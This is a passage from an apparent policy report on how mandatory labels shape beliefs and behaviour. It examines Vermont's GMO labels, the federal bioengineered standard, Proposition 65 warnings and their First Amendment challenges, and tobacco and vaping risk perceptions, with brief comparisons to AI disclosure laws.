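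The soup was Campbell's, which the team chose as the product most likely to have carried a label. In that respect the result is a better test of the label than the cereal data, but it covers only one brand in about 56 Vermont stores over four weeks. In the 2020 version, the price of the soup rose by about 5% relative to the control states that July, so the estimate depends on how well the model removes the effect of price. Shoppers may also have been reacting to news about the law, which Vermont's governor and Senator Bernie Sanders celebrated at a statehouse rally on July 1. Google searches for "GMO" in Vermont reached their highest level that month. Some of the gain for non-GMO and organic food could also have come from manufacturers no longer shipping certain products.

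Thomas and colleagues also found that sales of non-GMO products fell by 3.5% in Vermont, relative to the control states, after the governor signed the law in 2014. This seems to contradict the cereal study, but the control states, Washington and Oregon, held their own close votes on GM labels in 2013 and 2014. If debate raises non-GMO sales, it would have raised them there too, and the comparison would understate its effect in Vermont.

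Labels can also lead manufacturers to change their ingredients, whatever shoppers think of the label. Carter and Schaefer, in research that Thomas and colleagues cite, found that food companies responded to Vermont's law by replacing sugar from GM beets with cane sugar, which is not GM. Beet sugar then sold at a 13% discount.

### Why the argument can matter more than the label

A shopper who treats a mandate as a sign of danger can do so as soon as they hear of it, which in Vermont could have been in 2013 or 2014. Such a shopper learned nothing new from the label in July 2016, and anyone who wanted to avoid GM food could already look for a non-GMO seal. Aaron Adalja made the second point in Chicago Booth Review's *Why the New Federal GMO Food Labels Are Unlikely to Affect Sales* (2022), calling the voluntary label a "beacon" by which consumers had sorted themselves.

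Accounts differ on how much campaigning there was in Vermont. Kolodinsky and Lusk wrote that there were no campaigns to sway opinion because the legislature passed the law without a ballot. But organizers told Adalja and colleagues that their coalition, Vermont Right to Know, ran a series of campaigns after the law passed, mostly in person at local venues. The state also ran campaigns and asked the public to comment on the rules. Kolodinsky and Lusk found that Vermonters were no more likely to have sought or seen information about GM food after the labels arrived than before, but that would also be true if the campaigns had been running all along.

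It is harder to tell whether the debate informed people or alarmed them, because cereal sales would look the same either way. People who searched for "GMO" most often went on to a Wikipedia article, a page by the Non-GMO Project and an educational page by the journal Nature, so they saw both neutral information and material from an organization with a stake in the debate. Surveys by the Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who think GM food is worse for health rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018. Americans were debating GM food and labels were spreading in those years, but without a comparison group we cannot attribute the rise to either.

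A survey that compared Europeans' beliefs about AI just before and just after August 2, 2026, when the EU's labeling duties took effect, would miss any effect the preceding years of argument had on those beliefs.

### The federal "bioengineered" label

The federal law that displaced Vermont's required the US Department of Agriculture to write a national standard and barred states from imposing a different one. The standard became mandatory on January 1, 2022. Companies must disclose that a food is "bioengineered", and they can do so by printing the words or a symbol, offering a text message, or printing a QR code with the line "Scan here for more food information".

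According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* (Collins, 2025), the department doubted the codes from the start. Its own study concluded that they would not give shoppers adequate access to the disclosure "under ordinary shopping conditions at this time". The department kept the codes because it believed the law required them. A line that offers "more food information" is unlikely to alarm anyone, since it does not mention genetic modification, but for the same reason it informs only people who scan the code.

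The department also exempted foods so refined that tests cannot detect modified genetic material. This was a large exemption because many processed foods contain oils, sweeteners and starches from GM crops. Yeh and colleagues found signs that shoppers who have seen a GM label assume unlabeled food is non-GM, which is often wrong under the federal rule.

Retailers and campaign groups sued the US Department of Agriculture over its labelling rules in 2020. Hightower (2026) recounts in *9th Circuit Court tells USDA's Agricultural Marketing Service to rework bioengineered food* that a district court ruled against the QR-code and text-message rules in 2022 but left them in place. In October 2025, the appeals court told the lower court to strike down both digital options. It also held that a food may contain modified material even if none is detected. It let the department keep the word "bioengineered",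 although the plaintiffs wanted more familiar terms such as "GMO".

In August 2026 the district court gave the department until January 1, 2028. Companies can follow the existing rules until then, according to Wiley's *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline* (2026), and the department plans to write replacements in the meantime. Zimmerman (2026) reported in *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling* that more ultraprocessed foods could carry a label after that date.

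Few studies have measured the federal label's effect on sales, and the available figures are forecasts based on Vermont. Adalja and colleagues predicted no significant change in the short run unless new campaigns against GM food began. In Penn State's *Mandatory labeling on genetically engineered foods may reduce customer purchases*, Linlin Fan expected the federal label to have a smaller effect than Vermont's because the federal rule has a higher threshold (5%, compared with 0.9% in Vermont) and lets companies use a code instead of words.

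Unless the department changes the rules first, the 2028 deadline will move some products from a QR code to plain words or a symbol, and many refined foods will carry a disclosure for the first time. These changes will come years after the main public debate. If researchers survey shoppers' beliefs before and after, and compare these products with ones that already had printed labels, they could come closer than anyone did in Vermont to separating the label's effect from the debate's.

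## How one warning for large and small risks misleads: Proposition 65

California's Proposition 65, which 64% of the state's voters approved in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that cause cancer, birth defects or other reproductive harm. Its warnings name a harm, whereas GM labels describe how a food was made. According to *Efficient Warnings, Not “Wolf or Puppy” Warnings* (Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2019), few voters knew about the warnings, and most thought they were voting to protect drinking water and control toxic waste. The warning is binary, so it reads much the same whether a product's risk is tiny or large.

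### Who has to warn, and who warns anyway

California keeps a list of about 900 chemicals "known to the state" to cause cancer or reproductive harm. The state's own experts can add a chemical, but the state must also adopt the findings of certain other bodies, including the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC). A chemical can be listed on evidence from laboratory animals alone.

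A business with ten or more employees must warn about a listed chemical unless it can show that exposure is very low. For cancer, the limit is one extra case among 100,000 people exposed over a 70-year lifetime. Robinson and colleagues put the cancer risk of smoking at over 1 in 10, more than 10,000 times that limit.

Private citizens bring most Proposition 65 lawsuits. Anyone can sue 60 days after notifying the business and public prosecutors, provided no prosecutor has taken up the case. Those who win keep a quarter of the penalty, which can reach $2,500 a day for each violation, and recover their legal fees. The plaintiff only has to make a credible claim that the product contains some of a listed chemical, and the business must then prove that the amount is too small to matter. The state's attorney general can declare a case meritless but cannot stop it. *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous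 Law* (Polsky and Schwarzman, 2020) cites a count of more than 5,000 suits and 22,000 notices.

Printing a warning costs less than fighting a lawsuit, so many firms warn without finding out whether they need to. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, the state argued that nobody had forced such firms to speak. The judge disagreed because even a business able to prove its product safe might have to pay to prove it in court. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, a typical California hotel has to warn guests about items including carpets, soap, candles and beach sand, which can contain a carcinogenic form of silica.

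Some risky products carry no warning. Robinson and colleagues note that the state exempts natural carcinogens in food, such as the aflatoxins in peanuts, out of deference to its farmers. Wine bottles need no Proposition 65 warning, although shops must display a sign about alcohol. Shoppers therefore cannot assume that products without a warning are safer than those with one.

### One belief for a hundred products

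Suppose a hundred products carry the same cancer warning. Ninety-nine of them have a lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000, the lowest that requires a warning, and one has a risk of 1 in 10, about the same as smoking. A shopper who knows this mix but cannot tell the products apart should give each of them the average risk:

(99 × 1/100,000 + 1/10) ÷ 100 ≈ 1/1,000

That estimate is about 100 times too high for 99 of the products and about 100 times too low for the dangerous one. The shopper has reasoned perfectly and is badly wrong about every product, because a binary label pools unequal risks. A different estimate would only move the error:

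| Shopper's estimate for any labeled product | The 99 low-risk products | The dangerous product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 ("like cigarettes") | 10,000 times too high | Correct |
| 1 in 1,000 (the average) | About 100 times too high | About 100 times too low |
| 1 in 100,000 ("they put it on everything") | Correct | 10,000 times too low |

The second shopper is right about the average risk but is off by an average of 0.2 percentage points per product, twice as much as someone who thinks all hundred products are harmless.

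The label still helps a shopper who is willing to give up all hundred products, since that removes the dangerous one. Few people will do so if the warning is on carpets and candles. If 100,000 people use each product, the dangerous one will cause 10,000 cancers and the other 99 together will cause 99. Someone who gives up ten labeled products at random has a one in ten chance of avoiding the dangerous one.

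Precautionary warnings make the pooling worse. Suppose the makers of another 900 products, none with any cancer risk, add the warning to avoid lawsuits. The average risk of a labeled product falls to about 1 in 10,000, and a shopper who judges by that average will now underestimate the dangerous product's risk by a factor of about 1,000. Each company acted sensibly, but together they made the dangerous product harder to identify, because safe products are now more likely to carry the warning. In the Bayesian terms used for GM food, the warning's likelihood ratio has fallen.

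### What people take the warning to mean

Kip Viscusi tested the Proposition 65 warning's wording in a 1988 survey, which Robinson and colleagues summarize. The survey took place in Illinois, so the warning named that state instead of California. Respondents imagined the warning on a product such as breakfast cereal and compared it with cigarette warnings. 69% thought it implied the same risk as the 1966 cigarette warning, which read "Caution: Use of this product may be hazardous to your health", and 48% thought it implied the same risk as a version of the stronger 1969 warning, which called the product "dangerous".

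These answers may partly reflect how mild the 1966 wording was. People can find two vague sentences about equally alarming without believing that cereal is as deadly as tobacco. Viscusi also measured perceived risk more directly, by asking people to place the product on a scale. Of the respondents, 21% put it below one can of cola sweetened with saccharin, 44% put it between the cola and a pack of cigarettes, and 35% put it between one and five packs.

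Whether the 35% were wrong depends on how much cereal they had in mind. A pack a day for 50 years is about 18,000 packs. If smoking that much carries 10,000 times the risk that triggers a warning, and each pack adds equally to the risk, then eating a food at the trigger level for a lifetime is about as risky as smoking two packs in total. Respondents were therefore roughly right if they were thinking of a lifetime of cereal, but wrong by a factor of thousands if they thought one box was as bad as one pack. The second reading seems more natural, since people compare a box with a pack more readily than they add up decades of breakfasts, and Robinson and colleagues treat the answers as a large exaggeration.

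The survey also measured first impressions. Unlike Californians, people in Illinois did not see the warning in every parking garage, so a cancer warning on cereal would have surprised them. The result is good evidence that the wording can alarm someone who notices it, but weaker evidence of what Californians believe today.

For nearly three decades after Proposition 65 became law, California had only anecdotal evidence of how well the warnings informed people. It commissioned a study in 2015, when it was planning to change the wording. UC Davis Extension's *Proposition 65 Clear and Reasonable Warning Regulations Study* (2015) surveyed 1,527 people waiting in 19 Department of Motor Vehicles offices. Each person saw an old and a proposed warning side by side and chose the more helpful one. More than 75% chose the proposed version, and 66% preferred warnings that named the chemical. People most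 often said that the names made them feel better able to make an informed choice.

The researchers did not ask respondents how large they thought the risk was. They defined an effective warning as one that people found helpful, so a wording that made everyone overestimate the risk tenfold could still have been rated the most effective. Respondents' liking for chemical names was unrelated to whether they had heard of the chemicals. A name can help someone who looks it up, and over half of respondents said they were at least somewhat likely to visit the state's website if they wanted to know more. For anyone else, an unfamiliar name adds little information about danger.

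In four more recent experiments, people rated a product lower when it carried the warning, and they rated the shop that sold it lower too. The size of the reaction varied with the type of product and where people lived. Lower ratings do not show whether people overestimated the risk, but the effect on the shop suggests that some of the blame is misplaced. A shop that stocks a labeled lamp is not necessarily more careless than its competitors, and its suppliers may just be more cautious about legal risk.

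### Wolves and puppies

Robinson and colleagues think the fault of Proposition 65 is that it gives the same warning for large and small risks, like raising the same alarm for a wolf and a puppy. Unlike the false alarms in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, these warnings are mostly true, since the chemical is usually there. But puppies, though they can bite, are far more common than wolves and do much less harm, so people soon learn to ignore the alarm.

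Robinson and colleagues predict two opposite errors. People who pay attention to the warning will put the product in the same class as cigarettes, while people who see the warning everywhere will disregard it, even on the few products that deserve it. Both predictions can hold because they concern different people, or the same person at different times.

Fried potatoes show how the warning can also fail to convey relative risk. Frying or baking potatoes produces acrylamide, a chemical on California's list, and fast-food restaurants have posted warnings about it. Someone who reacts by baking potatoes at home will still eat acrylamide, but without a warning. In 2003, a year after researchers discovered acrylamide in food, the state agency in charge acknowledged that warnings could put people off foods they need for a balanced diet and make them tire of warnings. It considered an exemption for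 chemicals that form in cooking but never adopted one.

People sometimes treat unequal risks alike even when a warning distinguishes between them. In 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration advised pregnant women and others of childbearing age to avoid a few high-mercury fish, such as shark and swordfish, and noted that seafood is an important part of their diet. Using supermarket scanner data, Shimshack and Ward (2010, as described by Robinson and colleagues) found that the households at risk bought less fish of every kind. They took in less mercury but also less omega-3, a fatty acid that helps a baby's brain develop. Shimshack and Ward estimated the net health loss at about $30 per household, whereas switching to low-mercury fish would have brought a gain of $587. So even when a warning distinguishes between products, people may not rank the risks accurately if the distinction is too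 much trouble to remember in a shop.

### Fewer chemicals without better-informed shoppers

Defenders of Proposition 65 can concede most of this and still think the law works. A company can avoid the warning by removing the chemical, which makes every customer safer, including those who never read labels. The makers of Liquid Paper, a correction fluid, changed its formula soon after the law took effect.

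Competition strengthens the incentive to avoid a warning. Robinson and colleagues give the example of a warning that would only modestly cut demand for a whole type of product. A monopolist might accept the loss, but a company with rivals could win many of their customers by being the first to avoid the label, and could lose many of its own by being the last to carry it. The researchers think something similar happened with trans fats, which American food companies have had to list on nutrition labels since 2006. Consumption fell by about 78% between 2003 and 2012, and much of the fall came from new recipes, although lawsuits, local bans and publicity also contributed.

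Polsky, who formerly litigated Proposition 65 cases for the state, and Schwarzman describe several less visible effects of the law. Retailers and manufacturers use the state's list of chemicals to decide which ingredients to refuse. Buyers can cite the list to get information from suppliers who would otherwise keep their ingredients secret. Legislators have drawn on it when restricting lead in jewelry and phthalates, a family of plastic softeners, in toys. None of these effects requires shoppers to understand a warning. Polsky and Schwarzman call their account "intentionally lopsided" because they set out to document the law's benefits and left its costs to others.

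Two later studies support them, according to Scientific American's *California Told Companies to Label Toxic Chemicals. Instead They’re Quietly Dropping Them*. In one, Jennifer Ohayon and colleagues interviewed business leaders in dozens of industries, who said that the law had led many companies to reduce or drop listed chemicals, partly to avoid lawsuits. In the other, published in 2024, Kristin Knox and colleagues examined levels of 37 chemicals in people's blood and urine. For the 11 chemicals with samples from both before and after California listed them, most levels fell after listing, in California and in the rest of the country.

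We would expect a national fall if companies sell the same product everywhere, but it makes the law's effect hard to prove because the rest of the country can no longer serve as a comparison group. Federal rules, bad publicity or a cheaper substitute could also lower levels everywhere. Eleven chemicals out of about 900 is also a small sample, and researchers could only use those that already had data.

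The same difficulty undermines the best-known evidence against the law. The Cato Institute's article compared cancer rates in the San Francisco area with those in Atlanta, Detroit and Seattle, allowing 10 to 19 years for the law to affect cancer rates. It found a few differences in California's favor, but these disappeared when the assumed delay changed slightly. If companies reformulated their products nationally, people in Atlanta benefited too, so the comparison would show little even if the law had prevented many cancers. Most cancers also have other causes, so a real effect could be too small to detect.

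Reformulating a product to avoid a warning does not always make it safer. The law firm Steptoe, a critic of the law, describes how companies switched from receipt paper containing bisphenol A, which had become a target for lawsuits, to paper containing bisphenol S, which California later listed as well. An unlisted chemical may be safer than a listed one, or scientists may not have studied it yet. The label gives companies a reason to avoid listed chemicals even when the substitutes are no safer.

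Companies also get no credit under a binary label for reducing a risk that stays above the warning threshold. In the earlier example, the maker of the dangerous product could cut its risk from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, preventing 99% of the cancers it causes, and still have to print the same warning. A company just above the threshold has the strongest incentive to improve, although its product does the least harm of those that need the warning.

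Most current AI labels lack even this incentive. A company cannot remove California's notice about minors by improving its companion chatbot, so the notice does not give it that reason to make improvements, which seems to be what Proposition 65 has done best. The notice therefore has to be judged mainly on the information it gives people.

### New wording on the same binary label

California has revised the wording twice. Until 2018 the usual text was "This product contains a chemical known to the State of California to cause cancer". Since August 2018, the full warning has had to name at least one chemical and give the address of a state website, beside a yellow triangle with an exclamation mark. Companies could also use a short form with only the triangle, the words "Warning" and "Cancer", and the web address.

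Robinson and colleagues doubted that the 2018 changes would help. They thought the triangle might increase fear, and that few people would take the time to read a website and compare products. The UC Davis survey is somewhat reassuring about the triangle, since most people took it to mean "warning" and few said it scared them.

The 2025 revision changed the short-form warning, which had named no chemical and so gave shoppers nothing to look up. According to the state's sample wording, *Consumer Product Exposure Warnings*, the new short form must name one, as in "Risk of cancer and reproductive harm from exposure to [chemical]." Products made and labeled before 2028 can keep the old version no matter when they are sold.

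Naming the chemical in a warning lets shoppers notice that two products contain it, but not work out how much they will absorb, which determines the risk. Neither revision added any indication of how large the risk is, so a product just over the limit and one 10,000 times over it can still carry identical warnings.

### Which warnings American courts allow

The First Amendment to the US Constitution partly protects companies from having to deliver the government's messages. Courts are lenient about a compelled disclosure if it is "purely factual and uncontroversial", a test the Supreme Court set out in 1985. Such a disclosure needs only to be reasonably connected to a substantial public interest and not unduly burdensome. Otherwise, the state usually has to show that the requirement directly advances such an interest and goes no further than necessary. That is much harder to show, because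 a state can nearly always publish the message itself.

The leading case concerns glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. IARC classified it as "probably carcinogenic" to humans in 2015, so California had to list it, although the US Environmental Protection Agency and regulators in many other countries had concluded it was unlikely to cause cancer. Farm groups and its manufacturer, Monsanto, sued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for them in *Nawg v. Rob Bonta* (2023).

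The judges gave three main reasons. First, they found the word "known" misleading, because the state counts a chemical as known to cause cancer on grounds that an ordinary reader would not guess. Second, IARC had identified only a hazard, that glyphosate could cause cancer at some level of exposure, but readers would understand a risk, that it was likely enough to matter at the levels they actually encounter. Third, the scientific dispute made the warning controversial. California had offered a version that gave both IARC's view and the Environmental Protection Agency's, but the majority thought it still conveyed that glyphosate is unsafe.

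Judge Mary Schroeder, dissenting, pointed out that the last version of the warning consisted of five accurate sentences. She objected that the majority found it controversial because of the disagreement it disclosed. Groups supporting the state cautioned that large companies could manufacture a scientific controversy to avoid a required warning. The majority granted that this concern might have some validity but saw no sign of a manufactured controversy in this case.

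The scientific dispute over acrylamide is much more even. IARC and two US agencies consider it a probable or likely human carcinogen, mainly because it causes tumors in rodents at high doses. The industry's expert reviewed 62 studies of people and found no consistent link between acrylamide in food and cancer. The state's experts replied that cancers take decades to appear, that people's diets are hard to track, and that some recent studies find a link. The final version of California's warning quoted an agency's finding word for word, but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck it down in May 2025 because people would conclude that eating the food raised their risk of cancer, which scientists have not settled.

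In August 2025 the same district court barred new lawsuits over titanium dioxide in cosmetics, according to Morgan Lewis' *Court Holds Prop 65 TiO2 Warning Violates First Amendment* (2025). A fourth injunction, in June 2026, covers diethanolamine, an ingredient in many shampoos. The attorney general agreed to it without conceding that the warning was unconstitutional, according to Arnold & Porter's *Federal Court Permanently Enjoins Prop 65 Cancer Warnings for DEA in Cosmetics* (2026). Arnold & Porter expects more challenges to warnings about chemicals that California listed without direct evidence of cancer in humans.

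These courts judge a warning by its overall impression, so a signaling effect can count against a warning even when every word of it is true. The judges in the glyphosate and acrylamide cases did not rely on surveys of what readers believe. The Ninth Circuit quoted an earlier decision that no survey is necessary when the possibility of deception is "self-evident". The rulings are therefore poor evidence that Proposition 65 warnings mislead people, although Viscusi's survey gives some reason to think the judges were right.

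The rulings suggest that for AI, disclosures of plain fact are legally safest. A company can hardly dispute that its chatbot is a machine, and a notice that AI outputs may be inaccurate, as New York's legislature has proposed, would be hard to call controversial. A warning that chatbots cause depression or dependence in teenagers would be much easier to challenge, because the research is recent, experts disagree, and evidence that some users were harmed shows that a hazard exists but not how likely harm is for a typical user. California's notice about minors falls in between, because a company could argue that the notice's overall message is that chatbots harm children.

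The Ninth Circuit upheld a safety notice in an earlier case about cell phones. Berkeley had required shops to tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. The notice repeated a federal rule that manufacturers already had to disclose, and it did not claim that phones cause cancer. By the same logic, a state could more easily defend a law that makes a chatbot company repeat a limit it already sets, such as a minimum age, than one that makes the company declare its product harmful.

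## What tobacco warnings do to beliefs and to behavior

Proposition 65 warnings mislead people mainly because they use the same words for large and tiny risks. Cigarette warnings avoid that problem because tobacco kills nearly six million people a year and no brand is safe, so a warning that frightens smokers is hard to call a false alarm. Tobacco warnings also have a long research record. In 1966 the United States became the first country to require them on cigarette packs, and researchers have since found only a loose connection between what smokers believe and what they do.

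### Do smokers overestimate the danger?

American pack warnings name diseases that smoking causes but not how many smokers get them, so people have to guess. In a 1990 paper, Kip Viscusi analyzed a survey that asked Americans how many of 100 cigarette smokers would get lung cancer because they smoke. The average answer was about 43, while Viscusi put the true number between 5 and 10. Smokers guessed lower than other people, but their answers were still several times too high.

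Cigarette companies can use this result to argue that their customers knew the risk and accepted it, and Viscusi has testified for them as an expert witness. His numbers are therefore worth checking, but other researchers got similar ones. When Daniel Romer and Patrick Jamieson asked 14- and 15-year-olds much the same question, the average answer was 61 in 100.

Krosnick, Malhotra and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptions of health risks of cigarette smoking*, don't dispute that people give high numbers when asked how many of 100 smokers will get lung cancer, but they object to the question. It doesn't specify how much the smokers smoke or for how long, so no medical statistic is the right answer. People also tend to overestimate whatever outcome a question mentions. If interviewers asked how many smokers will *not* get lung cancer, those answers would probably be too high as well, and the answers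 to the two questions would add up to more than 100.

Krosnick and colleagues instead asked people to estimate how many of 1,000 people who never smoked would get lung cancer, and how many of 1,000 people who smoked a pack a day for 20 years, starting at age 20, would get it. Subtracting the first answer from the second gives the number of extra cancers a person blames on smoking. Dividing the second by the first gives the perceived relative risk, or how many times as likely the person thinks smokers are to get the disease. A tendency to guess high affects both answers, so it partly cancels out in the ratio.

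The actual figures are about 4 in 1,000 for nonsmokers and 30 in 1,000 for smokers. Each of the other rows in this table shows an illustrative pair of answers that would produce both the median difference and the median ratio in one of the surveys.

| | Lung cancers per 1,000 nonsmokers | Lung cancers per 1,000 smokers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual risk | 4 | 30 | 26 | About 7 |
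| Smokers and ex-smokers, 2000 | 133 | 333 | 200 | 2.5 |
| Smokers and ex-smokers, 2009 | 77 | 192 | 115 | 2.5 |
| People who never smoked, 2009 | 72 | 352 | 280 | 4.9 |

The typical respondent to a 2000 survey thought smoking caused 200 extra lung cancers per 1,000 smokers, nearly eight times the real number, but also thought it made lung cancer only 2.5 times as likely, when the true ratio is about 7. Both errors arose because this respondent overestimated lung cancer 11-fold among smokers and 33-fold among nonsmokers, so smoking seemed to add a lot to a risk that was already large. Overall, 76% of respondents overestimated the difference and 75% underestimated the ratio, so at least half did both.

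Nearly one in five people answered exactly 500 for smokers, which may just mean they had no idea. If everyone who answered 500 to either question is excluded, the median ratio rises to 3.5, and 71% of the remaining people still have ratios below 7.

The benchmark is imperfect because it counts deaths, while the questions were about getting the disease, and because it applies to people who smoked for only 20 years. Robinson and colleagues' work on Proposition 65 put the cancer risk of smoking at over 1 in 10. If respondents overlooked the "20 years" and pictured a lifelong smoker, they overestimated the absolute risk by less than the table suggests and underestimated the ratio by more.

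The dispute is partly about whether the difference or the ratio between smokers' and nonsmokers' risk matters more. A smoker who wants to know how much harm smoking does needs the difference, because a tiny risk multiplied by seven may still be tiny. On that measure, Viscusi is right that most smokers do not underestimate the risk of lung cancer. Krosnick and colleagues argue that smokers don't think in terms of the difference. In all three of their surveys, people who perceived a high ratio were more likely to have quit. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of perceived ratio was associated with a rise of 14 to 18 percentage points in the probability of having quit. The same move in perceived difference was associated with rises of 0.3, 1.6 and 6.6 points in the three surveys.

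These are correlations, and Krosnick and colleagues acknowledge that people may adjust their beliefs to justify what they already do. Someone who has quit smoking, for example, has a reason to believe that quitting was worthwhile. So the surveys don't show that teaching smokers the ratio would make them quit.

Viscusi's finding also concerns the disease people most readily connect with smoking. In one survey, 81% of Americans linked smoking with cancer, but fewer than one in ten linked it with stroke or bronchitis. People can exaggerate one danger of a product and be unaware of others, and a study of lung cancer alone would miss that lack of awareness.

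### What picture warnings changed

A stronger warning might do little if smokers already overestimate their chance of lung cancer. In *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016) tested stronger warnings on 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina. For four weeks, staff put new labels on cigarette packs the smokers brought in. Half the smokers, chosen at random, got labels with a picture of a harm of smoking and a line of text, which covered the top half of the front and back. The other half got one of the existing text warnings in its usual place on the side.

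Over the four weeks, 40% of the smokers with picture warnings tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% of those with text warnings. At the end, 5.7% of the picture group had not smoked for a week, compared with 3.8% of the text group. The smokers reported this themselves, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The picture warnings were also larger and more prominent than the text ones, so the images may not explain the whole difference.

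The smokers also rated their chance of getting heart disease, cancer or a permanent breathing problem if they kept smoking, on a scale from 1 ("no chance") to 5 ("certain"). After four weeks the average was 3.4 in both groups. Fear of the warning differed much more, at 2.4 with pictures and 1.8 with text. A score of 3.4 is between "moderate" and "high", so the smokers had room to raise their estimates but did not.

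In *Negative affect, message reactance and perceived risk* (2018), Hall, Sheeran and colleagues used mediation analysis to study how the pictures worked. This method divides an effect into paths through intermediate steps, and the strength of each path is the product of its two links. The pictures raised negative emotions such as fear, sadness and disgust by 0.40 on a standardized scale, and each further unit of emotion was associated with 0.41 more intention to quit. The path through emotion therefore had a strength of 0.40 × 0.41, or about 0.16. The pictures also reduced intentions to quit through reactance, which is annoyance at a message that seems to limit one's freedom, but only by 0.04. They had no overall effect on perceived risk, so the path through it was close to zero.

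Brewer, Parada and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Why Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Quit Attempts*, repeated the analysis for actual quit attempts and found that perceived risk explained none of the effect. The pictures worked by upsetting people and keeping the message in their minds, partly because smokers talked about them more. They also led some smokers to avoid looking at the warnings, and those smokers were more likely to try to quit.

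Two points weaken this account. First, the researchers could randomly assign the pictures but not the emotions people felt. Smokers who already wanted to quit may have found the pictures more upsetting, which would produce the same correlation. Second, the paths in Hall and colleagues' model add up to 0.13, including two small ones that combine feelings and perceived risk, but the overall correlation between pictures and intentions to quit was only 0.08. Either the model overestimates the effect of emotion, or the pictures also discouraged some people from quitting in a way the team did not measure.

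The trial measured perceived risk by having smokers rate their own chance of illness and how badly it would affect their lives. The smokers were not asked about nonsmokers, so the trial could not detect a change in the perceived ratio of smokers' risk to nonsmokers', the belief associated with quitting in Krosnick and colleagues' surveys. The safe conclusion is that the pictures did not make smokers think they were more likely to fall ill.

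Brewer and his teammate Kurt Ribisl have worked as paid experts in lawsuits against tobacco companies, on the opposite side from Viscusi. If that work had biased them, one would expect them to find that warnings teach smokers about the danger, but they found otherwise.

Most other experiments also found that pictorial warnings did not raise perceived risk. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015), from the same research group, pooled 37 studies with 33,613 participants and found no rise. Some evidence points the other way. *Graphic Warning Labels Elicit Affective and Thoughtful Responses from Smokers* (Evans, Peters and colleagues, 2015) reported a four-week trial and concluded that the pictures made smokers think as well as feel. In a later study, Evans and Peters reported that graphic labels raised both perceived risk and belief in myths about smoking.

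The evidence on behavior is less consistent. In *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions*, Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021) spent three months following daily smokers who were not ready to quit. Graphic warnings made branded packs less appealing and led smokers to think more about quitting, but they neither quit more often nor smoked less. Brewer and colleagues concede that their volunteers may have been unusually interested in quitting. Perhaps the warnings mostly change the behavior of smokers who are already close to deciding to quit.

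The pictures therefore changed what some smokers did without informing them about the size of the risk or exaggerating it. Few people will object to this when the product is cigarettes, but the same technique might also put people off a product with a very small risk. A survey of their beliefs would not reveal the problem, because people who had given up the product could still estimate its risk correctly.

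American judges have treated the emotion as a defect. In 2012 courts struck down an earlier set of pictures, describing them as "unabashed attempts to evoke emotion" and applying the limits on compelled speech that later stopped California's glyphosate warning. In UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Picture warnings on cigarette packs change behavior because they are upsetting* (2018), Brewer replied that the courts had misunderstood, because "feelings add meaning to facts". The trial partly supports Brewer, since the pictures led smokers to think more about the harms, but they increased fear much more. It therefore also supports the judges' description of how the pictures work, whatever one thinks of their legal conclusion. The Food and Drug Administration issued a new picture rule in 2020, but delays and lawsuits kept it from taking effect, and a federal judge in Texas blocked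 it in January 2025.

### How the response fades

A pack-a-day smoker could see the warning more than 7,000 times a year, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group. Habituation can begin within four weeks. In the weekly surveys of the North Carolina and California trial, smokers in both groups thought less about the harms of smoking over time (estimated trend −0.046). Negative emotions faded faster in the picture group, as one would expect, since the pictures had provoked more of them at first.

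While reactions to the warnings weakened over these weeks, smokers' intentions to quit rose (a trend of +0.070), and so did the number of times they decided against a cigarette (+0.137). Both groups showed these increases, including the smokers with the old text warnings, so some of the change may come from taking part in a study and answering questions about smoking every week. But the result is a reason not to judge a warning only by how strongly people react to it, because their behavior can continue to change as their reactions weaken.

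The impact of warnings also faded in longer studies. The systematic review *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products* describes one that followed smokers in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom and found a decline in all three countries. In another study in the review, responses to picture warnings fell more than responses to text warnings, but the pictures remained more effective throughout.

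Governments often try to slow the fading by rotating several warnings. The trial's researchers also recommended rotation based on their weekly data, although they did not test it. In the study of three countries, however, two rotating sets of warnings did not seem to wear out more slowly than a single set. The size of the warning may matter more than rotation.

After Australia added a warning that smoking causes blindness, smokers there were more likely to report knowing this, according to research in the same review. Many smokers had probably never connected blindness with cigarettes, unlike lung cancer. Warnings seem to inform people best when they contain a new fact, which would also explain why American pictures of familiar diseases changed so few beliefs. People may remember a new fact long after they stop noticing the label.

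### Why many people think vaping is worse than smoking

Beliefs about e-cigarettes have changed far more. Clinicians widely consider e-cigarettes less harmful than cigarettes, though not harmless. In 2012 nearly 3% of US adults thought they were more harmful than cigarettes, and by 2022 more than 30% did, according to UT Southwestern's *Is vaping more harmful than smoking cigarettes?* (2026). The share who thought they were less harmful fell from nearly 51% to about 17%. These figures come from 20,771 responses to a national health survey.

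This means people rank the risks less accurately, which can do harm even if their absolute estimates improve. A smoker who expects 40 lung cancers per 1,000 smokers and 50 per 1,000 vapers is much closer to the truth about smoking than the typical respondent in 2000, but has a reason to keep smoking rather than switch to vaping.

David Gerber, who co-led the research at UT Southwestern, says that people who rank e-cigarettes as more harmful than cigarettes are less willing to use them to quit smoking and more likely to switch from vaping to cigarettes. E-cigarettes combined with counseling help more smokers quit than nicotine patches or gum.

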